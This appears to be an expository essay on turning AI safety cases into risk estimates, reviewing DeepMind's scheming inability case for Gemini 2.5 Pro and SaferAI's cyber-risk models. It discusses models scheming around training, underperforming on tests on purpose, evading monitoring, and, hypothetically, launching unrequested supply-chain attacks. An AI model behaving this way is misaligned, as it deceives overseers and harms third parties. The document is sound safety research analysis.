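Even certainty about the seven days would not establish a limit on the damage. The expanded argument therefore includes a further inference, that an AI-enabled attack would not cause losses above $1 billion in the seven days after its detection because no earlier novel attack did. But the earlier attackers did not have the model, and counting losses from detection leaves out any that came before. Barrett and colleagues include among their doubts that novel attacks have gone undetected for many weeks.

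They also tested a way to quantify such judgements, using a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. Each copy was told to play an expert, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The copies gave probabilities, then revised them after receiving a summary of the panel's answers, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel was better calibrated than the forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight doubts about the template was valid. The estimate was 19% for the doubt that a model might scheme to get around further training, and between 62% and 73% for each of the other seven.

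Ten repetitions gave similar figures, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues value this reproducibility, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, because fifty copies of one model probably share most of its errors. Few of these doubts will ever be resolved as clearly as a Metaculus question, so the earlier success may not carry over. If the figures are right, the argument is weak. One doubt has a 73% chance of holding up, so the chance that none does is at most 27%, however the doubts depend on each other. The 27% applies to an unfinished template, and Barrett and colleagues expect further work to remove most of the doubts.

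Barrett and colleagues could not find a convincing way to estimate the risk from a novel attack that monitoring misses. Assurance 2.0 requires developers to assess the likelihood and severity of any risk they accept, and here they would have to do this for an attack that nobody can yet describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience in such cases.

Like Bloomfield and Rushby, they conclude that the scores are more useful for comparisons than as absolute values. In their example, removing the doubt about monitoring would raise the fragment's score from 0.17 to 0.25, while removing the doubt about shutting the model down would raise it only to 0.20. A team could reasonably start with monitoring, but a regulator could not learn from these scores how likely a damaging attack is.

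### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind has published an inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which concludes that the model cannot cause severe harm through scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend). The first premise is that a model would need both situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of what it is and where it is running) and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm this way. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

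*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the argument by six people, who spent about four person-months on it and had little contact with DeepMind. They found the case more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model, but they also found serious gaps in both premises.

DeepMind supports the first premise by arguing that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers consider this an intuitive analogy, without worked examples or data, and give two counterexamples in which a harmful change got past ordinary controls without any stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an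 estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a faulty software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur could easily do the same, but they make it hard to argue that severe harm requires exceptional stealth.

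For the second premise, the reviewers asked how strongly DeepMind's test results support each claim about the model.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks top human-level stealth of a kind that matters in deployment | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviours that the tests measure | Moderate |
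| It lacks basic situational awareness of a kind that matters in deployment | Weak |

The safety case needs at least one of the two stronger claims. A clear test result can give weak support, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an assessor starts out 50% sure that a model lacks the ability, and a model without it would fail the tests 99% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, a failure raises the assessor's confidence that the ability is absent to 95%. If a model with the ability would fail 60% of the time, a failure raises that confidence to only 62%. Such a model could fail that often because the tasks differ from real work, or because it underperforms on purpose. The reviewers note that DeepMind offers no proof against deliberate underperformance.

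The reviewers used words instead of numbers because any probabilities would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlap, and the main disagreement is about whether the tests measure the right ability and whether the results carry over to deployment. They use "weak" and "moderate" to describe how far the evidence favours a claim, not the probability that it is true. They did not assess overall confidence because too many doubts remained.

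Even with better tests, no one could estimate the probability of harm until the harm, the system and its number of users are specified. DeepMind's paper does not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. It is also unclear whether the case covers the model alone or includes its tools and memory, and how many of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use it.

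The review has limits too. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a recognised way to counter a developer's bias but can introduce another. They also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. If the evidence that a model lacks an ability is weak, that is not evidence that the model has it.

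### Estimating the harm directly

Barrett and colleagues suggest that future safety cases could put a probability into the top claim, for example that the chance of cyber losses above $X billion is at most Z%. Supporting such a claim would take an estimate of the harm itself. Murray and colleagues, many of them at the organisation SaferAI, published a method for producing one in December 2025. It has six steps:

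1. Choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probability of success and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these factors for attackers who get no real help from AI.
4. Choose a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, that is relevant to each factor.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
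6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total harm.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They measure harm in US dollars for simplicity, although attacks on infrastructure could also kill people. To estimate the probability of success, they divide an attack into steps based on MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. The attack succeeds only if every step does. As in the train calculation, each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

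One of the nine scenarios is a ransomware attack on a small business, in which criminals steal and encrypt files and demand payment. The following numbers are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Probability of getting in | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Probability of then running malicious code | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Probability of then spreading through the network | 0.50 | 0.50 |
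| Probability of then stealing data | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability of then encrypting files | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $35 million |

The chance that an attempt succeeds rises from 5.0% to 7.8%. Expected damage rises 3.5-fold, although none of the four main factors rises by more than 56%. A developer who measured only whether the model helps people break into networks would miss most of the increase.

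For each factor, each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and how sure they are that the true value lies within that range. A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. Each run uses only one expert's values so that a pessimist's estimates aren't mixed with those of other experts.

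The width of the resulting range depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose each of the four main factors in the ransomware example could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, the total could be wrong by a factor of about four, giving a range of $9 million to $140 million. If they all go the same way, the total could be wrong by a factor of sixteen, giving a range of $2 million to $560 million.

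Murray and colleagues acknowledge two simplifications that could make their totals too low. They do not model how easier attacks tend to attract more attackers. Their ranges also cover only uncertainty about average values, so they probably underestimate the total where a few rare attacks cause most of the damage. Murray and colleagues recommend separately modelling these extreme losses, which a safety case about severe harm is meant to rule out.

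The estimates also depend on who makes them. Nine cybersecurity experts completed the full process for one scenario, and the team also tried using language models in place of experts to produce estimates at scale. When people and language models assessed the same scenario, they gave similar probabilities, but the language models predicted less total harm. The gap grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the two groups disagreed most about the most capable AI systems, which matter most for future decisions.

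The team tested whether an expert reviewer would catch wrong numbers by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities he had to check. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and does not show whether he would have noticed smaller errors.

The AI systems available at the time increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. These results assume that attackers can use all of a model's dangerous abilities, so they do not account for the developer's safeguards. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

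This approach has the advantage of being testable against later events. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the records show no change, something in the model is probably wrong. A claim that the risk is "acceptable" is much harder to check. Murray and colleagues also believe that their ranges and simulations can give high confidence in a top-level claim, even though doubts multiply across the steps of a safety case. That seems too optimistic. A simulation carries the experts' stated uncertainty through to the result, but it cannot correct that uncertainty if the experts are overconfident.

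### From a simulated rate to a probability of harm

Testers can also measure how often a model misbehaves in simulations, but the result is not a probability of harm. In a hypothetical example, a model with its safeguards off carries out an unrequested supply-chain attack in 30% of simulated runs. Such an attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on.

The 30% is a frequency of behaviour under test conditions, so it corresponds to the camera's miss rate in the train example. An estimate of harm needs the other factors as well. Suppose that a company gives the model 10,000 tasks a year, of which 1% resemble the simulated ones. Its safeguards let through 5% of attempted attacks, and one in ten of those harms somebody. If the simulated rate also holds in real use, then

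10,000 × 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.15 harmful attacks per year,

or about one in seven years. If the safeguards let through half of the attempts, the result is about one and a half a year. More simulations would make the 30% more precise, but they would not supply the other factors.

Such a result would be much stronger evidence against a claim that the model is unable to carry out the attack, since it did so in almost a third of simulated runs. The safety case would have to rely instead on safeguards, limits to the model's access, or evidence that the behaviour does not occur in real use.

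### What developers publish

According to Murray and colleagues, the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies set thresholds for what a model can do, rather than for the risk itself, and attach safeguards to each threshold. Anthropic, for example, has ranked models by AI Safety Level. Level 2, in the definition Barrett and colleagues quoted in 2025, covered systems with early signs of dangerous abilities that were not yet useful to an attacker, for instance because they were unreliable. An AI Safety Level resembles a safety integrity level in form, but the quoted definition contains no hazard rate, whereas a railway's integrity level comes with a range of them.

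DeepMind identified several possible flaws in its own scheming case and judged that the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers found no estimate of the remaining risk and no explanation of why it was acceptable. Elsewhere, DeepMind has reasonably argued that society should decide which harms count as severe, but a developer can still state the limit its own argument assumes. Without a stated limit, "severe" is as unquantified as "sufficient" is in a claim about training data.

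The judgement that a case will hold is also valid only for a limited time. The reviewers point out that developers are trying to improve situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth, because these make a model more useful. An inability argument becomes weaker as that work succeeds, and the reviewers want each case to state what observation would make it invalid.

### Which of the four views survives

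These safety cases fit the view that an argument shows only that developers have managed known problems. DeepMind looked for particular abilities, did not find them at a dangerous level, and attached no probability to the result. When a track detector passes a fog test, the result shows that it can handle the foggy images in that test. A model's failure on a stealth test gives weaker assurance, because the model may have an ability that the test did not bring out.

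A numerical target for a component is still workable when the use is narrow. A company that uses one fixed version of a model to sort customers' letters has an operating domain, an operational profile and a supply of real letters. If the model sorts 3,000 representative letters without an error, the company can claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000, as it could for any other classifier. The figure would not apply when the same model writes code or answers questions from strangers.

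Converting confidence in an argument into a bound on the probability of failure carries over least well. It requires a justified prior belief that the failure rate is low, but in the cyber example seven elements were enough to bring the score down to 0.17 or zero. It also requires a record of operation without failures, under conditions that will continue. Attackers change their methods until something works, so a year without a successful attack is much weaker evidence about the next year than a year without failures is for a train.

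The view that the probability of harm is a property of the whole system carries over best. The harm from a general-purpose model depends on who uses it, what they can reach with it and how well their targets defend themselves. The quantitative risk models make these factors explicit, but their figures rest largely on expert judgement. For an attack that has never happened, an AI developer has no data comparable to Waymo's count of injuries over 271 million miles.

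The whole-system view also requires work from the model's customers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, consider a fictional robot maker that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. They treat DeepMind's scheming case as a possible component case, which the robot maker could include in its own product's safety case. But they report that developers of advanced models do not currently supply such cases to customers. The robot maker would therefore have to base its argument mainly on controls it can check itself, such as reviewing and testing the code before it reaches a robot.
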